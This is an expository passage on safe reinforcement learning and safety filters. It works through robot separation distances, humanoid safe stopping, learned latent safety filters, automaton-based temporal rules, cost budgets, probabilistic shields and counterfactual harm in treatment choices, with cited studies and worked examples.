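S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensor's detection line, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The actual distance S must always satisfy S ≥ Sₚ (*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, 2025). Since Sₚ grows with the robot's speed, the rule defines a set of permitted combinations of distance and speed, just as d ≥ v²/(2b) does for the vehicle.

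Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give typical values for an industrial arm. The person walks towards it at v_h = 1.6 m/s, the arm needs T = 0.15 s to react and brakes at a = 2.5 m/s², and a single margin of C = 0.25 m replaces the last three terms. For an arm moving towards the person at speed v, the formula becomes

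Sₚ = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C

| Speed of the arm (m/s) | Person's movement (m) | Arm's movement (m) | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.10 | 2.87 |

The term v²/(2a) is the stopping distance, as it was for the vehicle. Most of the required distance comes from the person, who keeps walking while the arm slows down. T and a may differ for another arm, but engineers can measure them once and use the same boundary every working day.

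### A safe action in every state

A robot arm can stop, but the table requires a distance of 0.49 m even when the arm is still, and the arm cannot make a person keep that distance. The region is therefore closed only if every state with the arm at rest counts as safe, which is how Derajić treats a stationary mobile robot. Robot cells work on the same principle. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) examines, a laser scanner monitors two zones. The arm runs at full speed while both are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone, and stops when the person reaches the inner one.

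Stopping an arm is also very reliable, because it only requires cutting the power, which takes no computation. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop circuit in which two monitored switches disconnect the motors. The switches have a calculated rate of 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 79,000 years of continuous use.

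A drone's equivalent is to hover, which is a weaker guarantee. Hovering requires a working controller and lasts only as long as the battery, so a complete safe region for a drone must include only states with enough charge left to land. Hovering also doesn't protect the drone from an obstacle flying at it, which the drone has to start dodging early enough to avoid. Mestres and colleagues' drone dodged oncoming obstacles on real hardware while staying inside the arena.

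### Learning near the edge

The same mechanics govern a robot in every episode, and engineers can simulate them well enough to let the agent crash in simulation before it controls a real robot. The walking policy trained for about 520 million simulated steps, which is four months of walking at 50 decisions per second. The drone policy trained for about 790 million, or three months of flying. Mestres and colleagues varied friction, sensor errors, delays and other properties of the simulated machines, and the resulting policies worked on the real robots without further training.

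Their method corrects each policy update during training to keep the estimated safety constraint satisfied, or to restore it after a violation. It uses no filter at run time. In simulation, over five repetitions, the constrained humanoid left the walking region much less often than one trained without the constraint, and eventually received a similar reward. In the squatting task, a plain penalty for leaving the region worked about as well when it was the right size, but the researchers saw no way to find that size in advance. For the drone, larger penalties made ordinary training unstable.

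The robots were safer in practice than the guarantees imply, as the researchers acknowledge. A 10% chance of leaving the region in every ten seconds would mean a 47% chance of leaving within a minute. The theory does not prove even the 10% figure for these robots, because training used a discount factor of 0.99. For an episode of 500 steps, the researchers' formula then gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of leaving, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

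The racing assistant of Oh and colleagues shows that engineers do not need equations for the car. A neural network learned the safety value function from 12.8 million steps of simulated driving over three weeks. The training procedure deliberately steered the car into dangerous states, and any car that left the track or hit another car was put back on the track.

The researchers then tested the assistant on 83 people. Each drove alone for five minutes, then for ten minutes with the assistance assigned to their group, then alone again for five. One group of 29 had a filter that made small corrections early, another 29 had one that took over completely at the last moment, and the other 25 had no help. Failures were close to zero with the early filter. Drivers who had it left the track significantly less often than the unassisted group and had significantly fewer failures overall.

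This is good evidence that a learned region can protect a car from drivers of very different skill, but the conditions were unusually constant. Everyone drove the same car on the same simulated circuit, in ideal weather, with no wind or tyre wear. On a wet track the braking points would move, and the filter would have to account for the change.

### The price of caution

If the boundary is too strict, a robot usually loses only time, as when a drone takes a detour or an arm waits for a person to leave. The racing filter that corrected early was active for 30% of the driving time, compared with 20% for the last-moment filter, but its corrections were about 40% smaller on average. Lap times did not differ significantly between the groups, and drivers with the early filter were more satisfied than those with the last-moment filter or no filter.

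Caution can still greatly reduce a robot's output. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm that repeatedly moved objects for a little over four hours while a person, replayed from recordings, moved around it. The arm completed 41 rounds under the standard speed limit, which assumes that the person is always walking towards the arm at a constant speed. It completed 789 with a controller that used the person's measured acceleration and could deviate slightly from the planned path. That difference would matter to a factory owner, but nobody is injured because an arm waits too long, whereas a patient may be harmed if a doctor delays treatment.

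### A humanoid can't just switch off

A humanoid can't be stopped safely by cutting its power, as an arm can. Ding and colleagues at Siemens point out that a walking robot would fall and endanger anyone next to it. Its safe state is standing still and balanced, which its controller has to keep working to maintain. An abrupt halt can also topple the robot, so if one foot is in the air when the command to stop arrives, the robot usually has to complete the step first.

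In one test cell, a Unitree G1 carried small cubes along a conveyor, and a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it) guarded the open side. The robot took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop, or about 1.1 seconds at worst once detection and communication were included. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the 3 m by 1.5 m cell, and the robot may also be walking towards the curtain.

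The researchers also interrupted the robot's radio link in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes out of twelve are encouraging but statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Engineers have calculated failure rates for the switches that stop an arm, but nobody has calculated one for the balancing controller.

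Safety standards do not yet fully cover balancing robots either. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them and that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO has a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, at the committee-draft stage. It applies to industrial mobile robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A second part, on integrating these robots into workplaces, is to follow.

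A technical answer is to build the safe region around the stop itself. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, start with a fixed emergency controller that brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. For each state x they define

V_stop(x) = P( the emergency controller reaches the stance within a time limit, without a fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way )

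The safe region contains the states where V_stop(x) is at least some threshold α, such as 0.99. This uses the backup-policy idea, except that a neural network estimates the chance of a successful stop in advance, so the robot does not have to simulate the stop before each action. The network learns from simulated stops. Most states in normal operation are easy to stop from, so the simulations concentrate on states near the boundary, where the network makes the most errors. If the estimate falls below α, the robot stops automatically while it still can. Sun and colleagues have run the monitor on a real G1.

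So a humanoid has an action that usually keeps it safe, but the region where the action works is known only approximately. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this paper, accept that such a monitor can reduce the risk but say that a learned estimate cannot by itself support a safety certificate. A false alarm wastes some time. If the network wrongly judges that the robot can stop safely, the robot may fall the next time someone presses the stop button.

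### A spilled drink has no coordinates

Suppose a household robot carries a cup of tea past a laptop. No set of arm positions describes the accident, which is tea spilling on the laptop. The same arm movement is harmless if the cup is empty or if a tray is underneath instead of a laptop. Whether tea spills also depends on how the liquid is moving inside the cup, which the joint sensors do not measure. Engineers could add the liquid's shape and the identity of every nearby object to the state, but they would then need to measure these and model how they change.

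*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a learned state instead. A *world model*, a trained neural network, compresses the robot's camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change when the robot acts. A classifier labels the latent states that count as a spill. The method then applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability as before, with the world model in place of the equations of motion. It can detect a dead end, such as a container that has not spilled yet but has tipped too far for the robot to prevent a spill.

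In the experiments, the filter made small corrections that kept a human operator from spilling a bag of Skittles. It did not interfere with a policy that already worked well, and it made a worse one safer. It also worked with bags of other colours and against different backgrounds.

The failure states may also differ between homes or from one day to the next. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify them at runtime with an image of the situation to avoid. Its filter compares latent states with that image and counts them as failures if their similarity exceeds a calibrated threshold.

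Learned states let the robot detect the spill, but they make the dynamics less certain. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows that a world model can make impossible predictions about situations unlike its training data. In one predicted run, the robot entered the failure region and then jumped straight to a safe state. A filter that relies on such a prediction can approve the action that causes the accident. The paper proposes a filter that accounts for the model's uncertainty and also steers the robot away from situations the model cannot predict. This confines the robot to situations its training data cover, much as the delivery robot was kept off the footbridge.

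### People react to the robot

A wall does not react to how a vehicle drives, but a worker may step back when a robot arm speeds up, or come to trust the arm and lean in closer. The dynamics then depend on the robot's policy and can change as people get used to the robot, so a model fitted last month may be wrong today.

Robot standards avoid the need to predict what people will do by assuming the worst case within a limit, such as a maximum speed at which people move. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* describes experiments that used a limit of 2 m/s. If nobody moves faster than that, the robot can always halt before a person reaches it, whatever the person does. ISO (2024) extended this idea to moving machines in a new edition of ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, which adds a distance calculation for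 when the direction of a person's approach is unknown.

The guarantee holds only if people move no faster than the controller assumes. In the table of separation distances, an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 1.48 m. If a person runs at it from that distance at 3 m/s, they meet after about 0.39 seconds, when the arm is still moving at 0.4 m/s. Controllers that predict people's movements more precisely leave less margin for unexpected ones. When Parma and colleagues tested their more productive controller on the real arm, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum as a person approached quickly, and the arm was still moving towards the person because it could not reverse at once. The researchers suggest a larger safety margin, which would sacrifice some of the speed they had gained.

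The worst-case assumption is useless for some tasks, such as overtaking in a race. A car that is being overtaken can always swerve into the one beside it, so a filter that treated the other car as an opponent trying to cause a crash would have forbidden overtaking altogether. Oh and colleagues treated the other car as part of the environment instead, and the reduction in collisions was not statistically significant. This may be partly because drivers often tried to overtake in unsuitable places and went off the track before they could hit anyone, which would have kept the collision count low in the unassisted group. The filter did have a clear measured benefit at the edge of the track, which, unlike another car, does not move.

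### Robots that don't fit, and other machines that do

ISO 10218-2 excludes medical robots, consumer products, machines that lift or transport people, and service robots that the public can approach. ISO assumes a workplace where only working adults are near the robot, so using a fixed walking speed is more reasonable there than it would be around young children.

A robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them, so it cannot stay safe by keeping its distance. For tasks that involve contact, the same standard limits force and pressure instead, with different limits for different parts of the body. These limits also define a safe region. They work for healthy workers, whose limits researchers can measure in advance. A frail person may be injured by less force, so the robot would need to identify the person it is holding. It also cannot safely stop partway through lifting them.

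By contrast, the cooling system of a data centre is not a robot, but it can meet all five conditions. Thermometers show when the servers are too hot, and the limit is the same every day. If an ordinary controller with spare cooling capacity is available as a backup, it can take over whenever the temperature nears the limit, and engineers can measure how fast the room heats up without letting it overheat. Below the limit, a bad decision by the learning agent only wastes electricity.

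## Safety rules a region can state once memory is added

The regions described so far, including the temperature limit in a data centre, restrict only the current state. An episode satisfies such a limit if every state sₜ it visits is in a fixed set S, whatever the order. Many safety rules also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a hospital robot must disinfect itself before it enters a ward, and a patient may receive only a limited amount of a toxic drug in a lifetime. A set of rooms or symptoms can't express these rules. They require a set of *enlarged states*, which combine the original state with variables that record the relevant history.

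### Rules about order

Suppose a robot moves between three rooms in a row: a disinfection station, a hall and a ward. It starts in the hall and must not enter the ward before visiting the station. A region made only of rooms cannot express this rule, because including the ward lets the robot go there straight away, while leaving it out means the robot can never work there.

The remedy is an *automaton*, a device with a finite number of memory states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Here it starts in "not disinfected". It switches permanently to "disinfected" if the robot enters the station before the ward, or to "rule broken" if the robot enters the ward first.

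The *product* of the robot's world and the automaton pairs each room with each memory state. Let s be the room, q the memory state, L(s′) a label for what matters about the next room, and Δ the automaton's switching rule. The probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is then

P( s′ | s, a ) if q′ = Δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

The robot moves exactly as before, and the memory state follows from where it goes. Of the nine pairs, seven can occur:

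| Room | Not disinfected | Disinfected | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Cannot occur | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Hall | Allowed (start) | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Ward | Cannot occur | Allowed | Forbidden |

Once memory is added, the rule about order becomes an ordinary region. A safety filter blocks the move from hall to ward in the first column and allows it in the second. The procedure for removing dead ends works unchanged.

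The same construction works for every *regular safety property*. A safety property is a rule that, whenever it is broken, is broken at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterwards. Computer scientists call the sequence of events up to that moment a bad prefix. The property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise all the bad prefixes. "Never return more books than you have borrowed" is a safety property but not a regular one, because the number of borrowed books has no upper limit and a finite automaton can only count up to a fixed number.

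### How well this works for learning agents

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines the product with a backup policy that learns only to avoid violations. The method allows an action if the estimated probability of ever breaking the rule, assuming the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards, is below the limit for that step. The limits for all steps add up to the risk permitted for the episode, so the whole episode stays within that risk if the estimates are correct.

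One test used a grid of 225 squares, where one move in ten could go astray. After entering a square of one kind, the agent had to reach a square of another kind and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. The automaton for this rule has 22 memory states, so its product with the grid has 4,950 states.

| Method | Reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, no constraint | 32.7 | 0% |
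| Shield, exact dynamics | 26.3 | 99.7% |
| Shield, learned model of the dynamics | 23.2 | 99.6% |
| Shield, no model | 26.5 | 97.9% |
| Limit on average cost (the best of three such methods) | 21.3 | 97.9% |

The paper gives the target for this task as 99% in one place and 97.5% in another, and the shield without a model meets only the lower figure. In a small Pac-Man game with 8,124 states, the rule was to avoid the ghost in 99% of episodes. With exact dynamics, the shielded agent did so in 99.7% of episodes and earned nearly all the reward. Without a model, it avoided the ghost in only 89.4%. With a learned model, it came close to the target but earned only 6% of the reward. A large number of states can therefore make the method fail even when the rule needs no memory.

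The researchers also tried Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers, and required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking one up. They trained a neural network to predict violations from the history of the game instead of building the product, so the guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. The violation rate fell from 0.0018 to 0.00025 with no clear loss of score. The rule also has dead ends, such as when the submarine needs 12 steps to surface and has 10 left.

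Adding the automaton does not by itself enforce a rule. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracks rules of this kind with automata, but it gives each violation a score and limits only the average total. In a navigation task, two versions of the method hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for an unconstrained agent, and these differences are well within the noise.

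### Running totals

Doctors limit the total amount of doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, that a patient receives over a lifetime, because its damage to the heart accumulates. Suppose the limit is 450 mg per square metre of body surface and each treatment uses 60 mg. Two patients have the same tumour, blood counts and heart function today, but one has had two treatments and the other seven. The first has 330 mg left, while the second has 30 mg left and can't have another full dose. A safe region defined only by today's measurements would allow a full dose for both patients or for neither. Including the amount each patient has left makes it possible to allow the dose only for the first.

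In general, let c(sₜ, aₜ) be the cost of step t, which is never negative, and let ξ be the cap. The requirement is

P( Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ) = 1

Researchers call this an almost-sure cumulative constraint, because the total must stay under the cap with probability one and not just on average. Wachi and colleagues convert it into a limit on each step. They define the remaining budget η by

η₀ = ξ and ηₜ₊₁ = ( ηₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ) ) / γ

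and require c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ηₜ at every step. With γ = 1, η is simply the amount left, which for the second patient went from 450 to 390 and eventually to 30. With γ = 0.9, a budget of 10 and a first cost of 4, the new budget is 6/0.9, or about 6.7, because the next cost counts for only nine tenths as much. A lifetime dose needs γ = 1, since a dose does not harm the heart less for coming later.

If costs cannot be negative, capping the final total is equivalent to capping the running total at every step, because a total that exceeds the cap can never fall back below it. The two constraints can differ if the total can also fall, as a running deficit against a baseline policy can. With a cap of 3, a cost of 5 followed by a gain of 4 gives a final total of 1, which is within the cap, but the running total exceeds the cap after the first step.

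An agent with budget left may still have no permitted action. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a limit of 0.1 when every available action uses 0.5. Its method assumes an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state, which is impossible with a patient. The problem does not arise for the drug cap alone, because giving no dose uses none of the budget. But a robot that inspects a reactor may absorb radiation wherever it stands. If it absorbs 0.5 units per minute and needs four minutes to get out, it must turn back while it has at least 2 units left. The safe region is therefore the set of states where the remaining budget is enough for the exit route with the least radiation, just as the vehicle needed enough distance to stop.

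The record also has to be right. If another hospital gave the first patient 300 mg and nobody entered it, the filter will approve five more treatments when the patient has only 30 mg left.

### Rules about many episodes

Wachi and colleagues group six of seven common formulations of safety into two families. In the first, the limit must hold with certainty. A cap on the total cost and a fixed limit per step are both special cases of a per-step limit that can change over time. In the second, the limit applies to an average over episodes. Limits on the expected total cost and on the expected number of unsafe steps are both special cases of a changing per-step limit on the expected cost. The seventh formulation, which limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, belongs to neither family.

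Only the first of the two general forms gives a region, although they look almost the same. The second limits an average over episodes. If a step has a cost of 0 in half of all episodes and 2 in the other half, the average of 1 meets a limit of 1, even though half the episodes exceed it. Whether a high-cost episode is acceptable therefore depends on the costs in the other episodes.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for every limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, there is an example in which no filter can both guarantee safety and leave alone every policy that meets the limit. With a limit of 0, an ordinary filter does both. Suppose a delivery robot may crash in at most half of its runs. Traffic sends it north or south with equal probability, and on each side it can take a safe road or a shortcut that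 always ends in a crash. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side is acceptable, but one that takes it on both sides always crashes. When the robot is in the north and proposes the shortcut, the filter cannot observe what the robot would have done in the south. Blocking the shortcut interferes with an acceptable policy, while allowing it on both sides lets through the policy that always crashes.

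Designers therefore have to choose between two kinds of shield, which Heck and colleagues call optimistic and pessimistic. The optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on every path not taken. It blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions and can exceed the limit. The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those paths and keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a filter that allows no avoidable risk.

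Another option is to divide the risk in advance, for example by allowing the shortcut only in the north. *ProSh* (2025) does this by adding to each state an allowance for the expected cost the agent may still incur. After each step, the allowances of the possible next states must average roughly the current one. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) enlarges the state to limit the probability of harm, and requires the dynamics relevant to safety to be known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a range for the transition probabilities from samples and plans for the worst case within it. Learning is harder with an allowance because the agent has to decide how to divide it as well as what to do. In the test with 22 memory states, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* earned 19.0, compared with 26.3 for the shield of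 Goodall and Belardinelli. Each run can be checked against a fixed test, but a run that crashes within its allowance still passes.

A limit on the spread of results has no such remedy, because the spread belongs to the whole collection of episodes. If one policy earns 10 in every episode, its variance is 0. If another earns 10 in half its episodes and 20 in the rest, its variance is 25. A variance limit of 9 permits the first and forbids the second, but an episode that earns 10 could have come from either. (The limit also forbids a policy that never does worse than the permitted one, which makes it a doubtful safety rule.)

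Limits on the worst tail have the same difficulty. Suppose the average cost in the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 10. A policy that has a cost of 20 in 1% of episodes and zero in the rest meets the limit, with an average of 4. If the cost is 20 in 4% of episodes instead, the average is 16 and the policy breaks the limit. An episode with a cost of 20 can therefore occur under a policy that meets the limit or under one that breaks it.

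Checking whether an agent treats groups equally requires comparing episodes, each of which may involve only one person. If an agent offers a treatment to 60 of 100 patients in one group and 30 of 100 equally ill patients in another, each decision may be defensible, and the gap appears only in the totals. A hospital could treat all its patients as one long episode and add the totals to the state, but the filter might then have to refuse a patient in the first group because of how the agent treated earlier patients.

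### An agent that does nothing

An agent can satisfy a region constraint without doing its task. A vehicle that never leaves the starting line satisfies any constraint whose region contains that line. The hospital robot obeys the disinfection rule if it never leaves the hall, and a doctor who never prescribes doxorubicin never exceeds the cap. In one of Goodall and Belardinelli's tasks, the agent had to cross a slippery grid to a goal and avoid lava in at least 95% of episodes. Two methods that limit average cost avoided lava in 98.2% and 95.9% of episodes, but both earned zero reward because they never reached the goal.

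In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined liveness exactly in 1985. A property is a liveness property if every run, however it has begun, can still continue in a way that satisfies it. They also proved that every requirement on runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "reach the bay without hitting the wall" combines "never hit the wall" with "eventually reach the bay".

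No region can enforce a duty to act eventually, because no state shows that the agent has broken it. If a robot must eventually recharge and has waited for 1,000 steps, or a million, it can still recharge later. A region can, however, keep the duty achievable. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) construct a shield that blocks any action that would make the goal unreachable, such as passing through a one-way door that cuts the robot off from its charger. As they point out, the shield does not make the agent pursue the goal, so the robot can stand beside the charger for ever without recharging.

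A deadline turns the duty into a safety property, since the robot has broken the rule once time runs out. The time left becomes part of the state, and it falls whether or not the agent acts, so doing nothing is no longer safe. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, apply this to a drone that has to reach a moving charger. Their barrier function for a single visit is

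b = τ − ( D + wτ ) / ( u − d )

where τ is the time left, D the distance to the charger, w the charger's top speed, u the drone's top speed and d the strongest disturbance. The second term is the longest time the trip could take. With D = 120 m, w = 1 m/s, u = 5 m/s, d = 1 m/s and 60 seconds left, b is 60 − 45 = 15, so the drone can keep exploring. If it is still 120 m away with 40 seconds left, b is zero and it has to leave at once. For several visits, the method chooses a feasible order and applies the most urgent condition. The formula assumes that the drone can change direction instantly.

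A rule that requires an action by a deadline can conflict with a rule that forbids it. In a standard example that Georgescu and colleagues use, a mine pump must run at the next step if the water is high and must be off if there is methane. If both occur together, no action obeys both rules. Their system then weakens the specification and computes a new shield.

| Rule | Can a region state it? | What to add to the state |
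|---|---|---|
| Never enter a failure state | Yes | Nothing |
| Never do B before A | Yes | The automaton's memory state |
| Keep the total cost under a cap in every episode | Yes | The amount left |
| Do A before a deadline | Yes | The time left |
| Limit the average cost or the probability of harm | Only as an allowance divided in advance | The remaining allowance |
| Limit the spread or the worst tail of results | No | – |
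| Treat groups equally | Not within one person's episode | Totals for each group, if all cases form one episode |
| Do A eventually | No, only keep A achievable | – |

History also has a limit as a remedy: it never contains the result of an action that the agent did not take.

### What memory costs

Memory variables multiply the number of states, just as physical variables do. Adding two rules, with automata of 5 and 32 states, to the rule with the 22-state automaton would increase the total from 4,950 states to 792,000. Tracking a budget divided into 100 levels would multiply that by another 100.

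Checking actions becomes slower too. On the grid with 22 memory states, Goodall and Belardinelli's software ran at about 2,000 steps per second when it looked up the risks, about 525 when it calculated them from a learned model, and about 60 when it estimated them from 10,000 simulated runs. Learning doesn't have to slow down in proportion, because the automaton is known. Once the agent has seen where a move leads, it can work out the result for all 22 memory states. Without this shortcut, the agent learned much more slowly.

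Complicated rules can require a lot of computation before the agent starts. Designers often write them in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". In the worst case, the time to compute a controller grows double-exponentially with the rule's length n, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. Georgescu and colleagues use a restricted form of the language for which the time grows only polynomially.

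Adding memory also makes the boundary harder for people to inspect. An engineer can draw the vehicle's safe region as a single curve of distance against speed. The rule with 22 memory states needs 22 maps of the same grid, and tracking a remaining budget would require several maps for each state. A doctor can check the rule "no more than 450 mg in a lifetime", but would struggle to check a boundary that combines that limit with heart function, tumour size and a dozen other measurements.

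## Avoidable adverse outcomes and why a region misses them

A patient arrives at a hospital with a severe infection. The doctor gives one of the two antibiotics in stock, the fever keeps rising, and the patient dies on the third day. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the other antibiotic would have done. An *avoidable adverse outcome* is a bad result that a different available action would have prevented or made less likely. To identify one, we have to compare what happened with a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same patient if the doctor had acted differently.

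### Two hospitals with the same record

Suppose doctors at two hospitals choose the same one of two antibiotics, and both patients die. In the northern hospital, the other antibiotic would have cured the patient. In the southern one, the bacteria resist both antibiotics, so the patient would have died anyway. The patients' measurements are also the same, so the two records match, but only the northern death was avoidable.

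The general argument has three premises:

1. A region test looks only at the states that the agent visits.
2. Two environments can produce the same visited states and differ only in what an untaken action would have done.
3. A bad outcome can be avoidable in one of these environments and unavoidable in the other.

A region fixed in advance therefore allows both episodes or excludes both. If it excludes death, the southern doctor breaks a rule that was impossible to obey. If it doesn't, the northern doctor complies despite making a fatal mistake. Memory variables make no difference, because the two patients also have the same history.

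### When a region is enough

Control engineers can reasonably reply that the two hospitals need different regions. If the designers know how the bacteria respond to each drug, they can compute the maximal safe set for each hospital. In the north, the infected patient starts inside the set because one of the antibiotics keeps the patient alive. The doctor's choice then takes the patient out of the set. In the south, the patient is outside the set on arrival.

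A safe-region constraint works whenever the designers know the dynamics and failure is all or nothing. If an episode that ends in failure starts outside the maximal safe set, no policy could have guaranteed safety. If it starts inside, the agent leaves the set at a step where another action would have kept it in, and that step is the avoidable mistake. For example, a vehicle that crashes into a wall has made an avoidable mistake if it accelerated when it should have braked, but not if it started the episode too close to the wall to stop.

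Whether an adverse outcome is avoidable also matters in training. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, point out that it is unclear how much to penalise an agent that starts in a state where a violation may be inevitable. They constrain the harm the agent causes compared with a safe default policy, instead of counting every violation.

So a region can separate avoidable from unavoidable failures, but only because its designers built it using counterfactuals. To compute the maximal safe set, they need to know where every action leads from every state, including actions the agent never takes. Engineers have this knowledge for a vehicle with measured brakes, but doctors seldom have it for a patient.

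### Higher risk without a boundary

The reply fails when actions change the probability of harm without determining whether it occurs. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of death with the best available treatment and a 20% risk with the one the doctor chooses. The patient is outside the safe set under both treatments if it requires certain survival, and inside it under both if any chance of survival is enough. The doctor's choice therefore crosses no boundary, but 1,000 such choices lead to about 200 deaths, compared with about 100 under the best treatment.

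A fixed limit on risk does not solve this. A limit of 15% would catch the mistake, but it would also forbid every treatment for a sicker patient whose best option carries a 30% risk. A limit of 30% would allow the sicker patient's treatment, but the mistake would pass as well. What the two cases need is a comparison with the best available action. If q(s, a) is the risk of death when the doctor chooses treatment a in state s, the avoidable part is

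excess risk = q(s, a) − min over a′ of q(s, a′)

The excess risk is 10 percentage points for the mistake and zero for the sicker patient's best treatment. Designers could add it up over an episode, include the total in the state and cap that total. The cap would technically define a region, but all the useful information would come from q, and someone would still have to estimate q for treatments the patient did not receive.

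### Average harm and individual harm

Excess risk is an average over similar patients, and it leaves open which of them the choice harmed. Suppose 80% of patients survive with an older drug and 90% with a newer one. If a hospital gives everyone the older drug, 20 patients in 100 die, which is 10 more than necessary. It is tempting to conclude that exactly 10 of the 20 deaths were avoidable, but all 20 may have been. Both rows of this table fit the survival rates:

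| Per 100 patients | Survive with either drug | Survive only with the newer drug | Survive only with the older drug | Die with either drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmed by the older drug | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Most harmed by the older drug | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible limits on this share. With survival rates p_old and p_new, and no further information about the patients, they are

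max(0, p_new − p_old) ≤ share harmed by the older drug ≤ min(p_new, 1 − p_old)

which gives 10% to 20% here. A larger trial would measure the two survival rates more precisely but would not narrow this range, because no patient takes both drugs and reveals both outcomes. Kallus proves that outcome data settle the share only if, for practically every type of patient, the result of at least one of the two treatments is certain.

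The newer drug may harm people too. In the second row, 10 in 100 patients die with the newer drug but would have survived with the older one. A hospital can therefore choose the drug that is better on average and still have deaths that the other drug would have prevented. To prevent those deaths, it would have to know in advance which patients needed the other drug.

Knowing more about the patients can help determine how many of them a drug harms. Suppose a blood test divides them into two equal groups. In the first, 60% survive with the older drug and everyone survives with the newer one. In the second, everyone survives with the older drug and 80% with the newer one. The overall survival rates are still 80% and 90%, but we now know that the older drug harms exactly 20% of all patients, because 40% of the first group die with it but would have survived with the newer drug, and nobody in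 the second group dies with it. The hospital can also use the test to save everyone, by giving the newer drug to the first group and the older drug to the second. Most tests are much less informative. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that dividing patients into two suitably chosen groups is always enough to reach the tightest lower limit on the harm rate that the measured characteristics allow, and that the same is true of the upper limit.

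### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that a safe agent should distinguish between treatments even when they have the same survival rate. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Some of the patients it kills would have recovered without it.

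To measure the difference, Richens and colleagues compare each outcome with the one that a chosen default action would have produced. If U is how good the actual outcome is for the patient and U* is how good the default outcome would have been, the expected harm and benefit are

harm = E[ max(0, U* − U) ]
benefit = E[ max(0, U − U*) ]

If survival counts as 1, death counts as 0 and the default is no treatment, harm is the probability that a patient who would have survived untreated dies. The gentle treatment's harm is 0. For the risky treatment, Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is independent of the ability to recover untreated, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Benefit minus harm always equals the average improvement over the default. This is 0.3 for both treatments, since the gentle one has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while the risky one has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of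 0.1.

An agent that maximises average survival is indifferent between the two. Richens and colleagues make it prefer the gentle treatment by subtracting a penalty:

V = U − λ × harm

The constant λ sets how much benefit the agent will give up to cause less harm. Whether it should give up any is a moral question. The two treatments save the same number of people, so preferring the less harmful one depends on regarding a death caused by the doctor as worse than one caused by the disease.

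### Why definitions without counterfactuals fail

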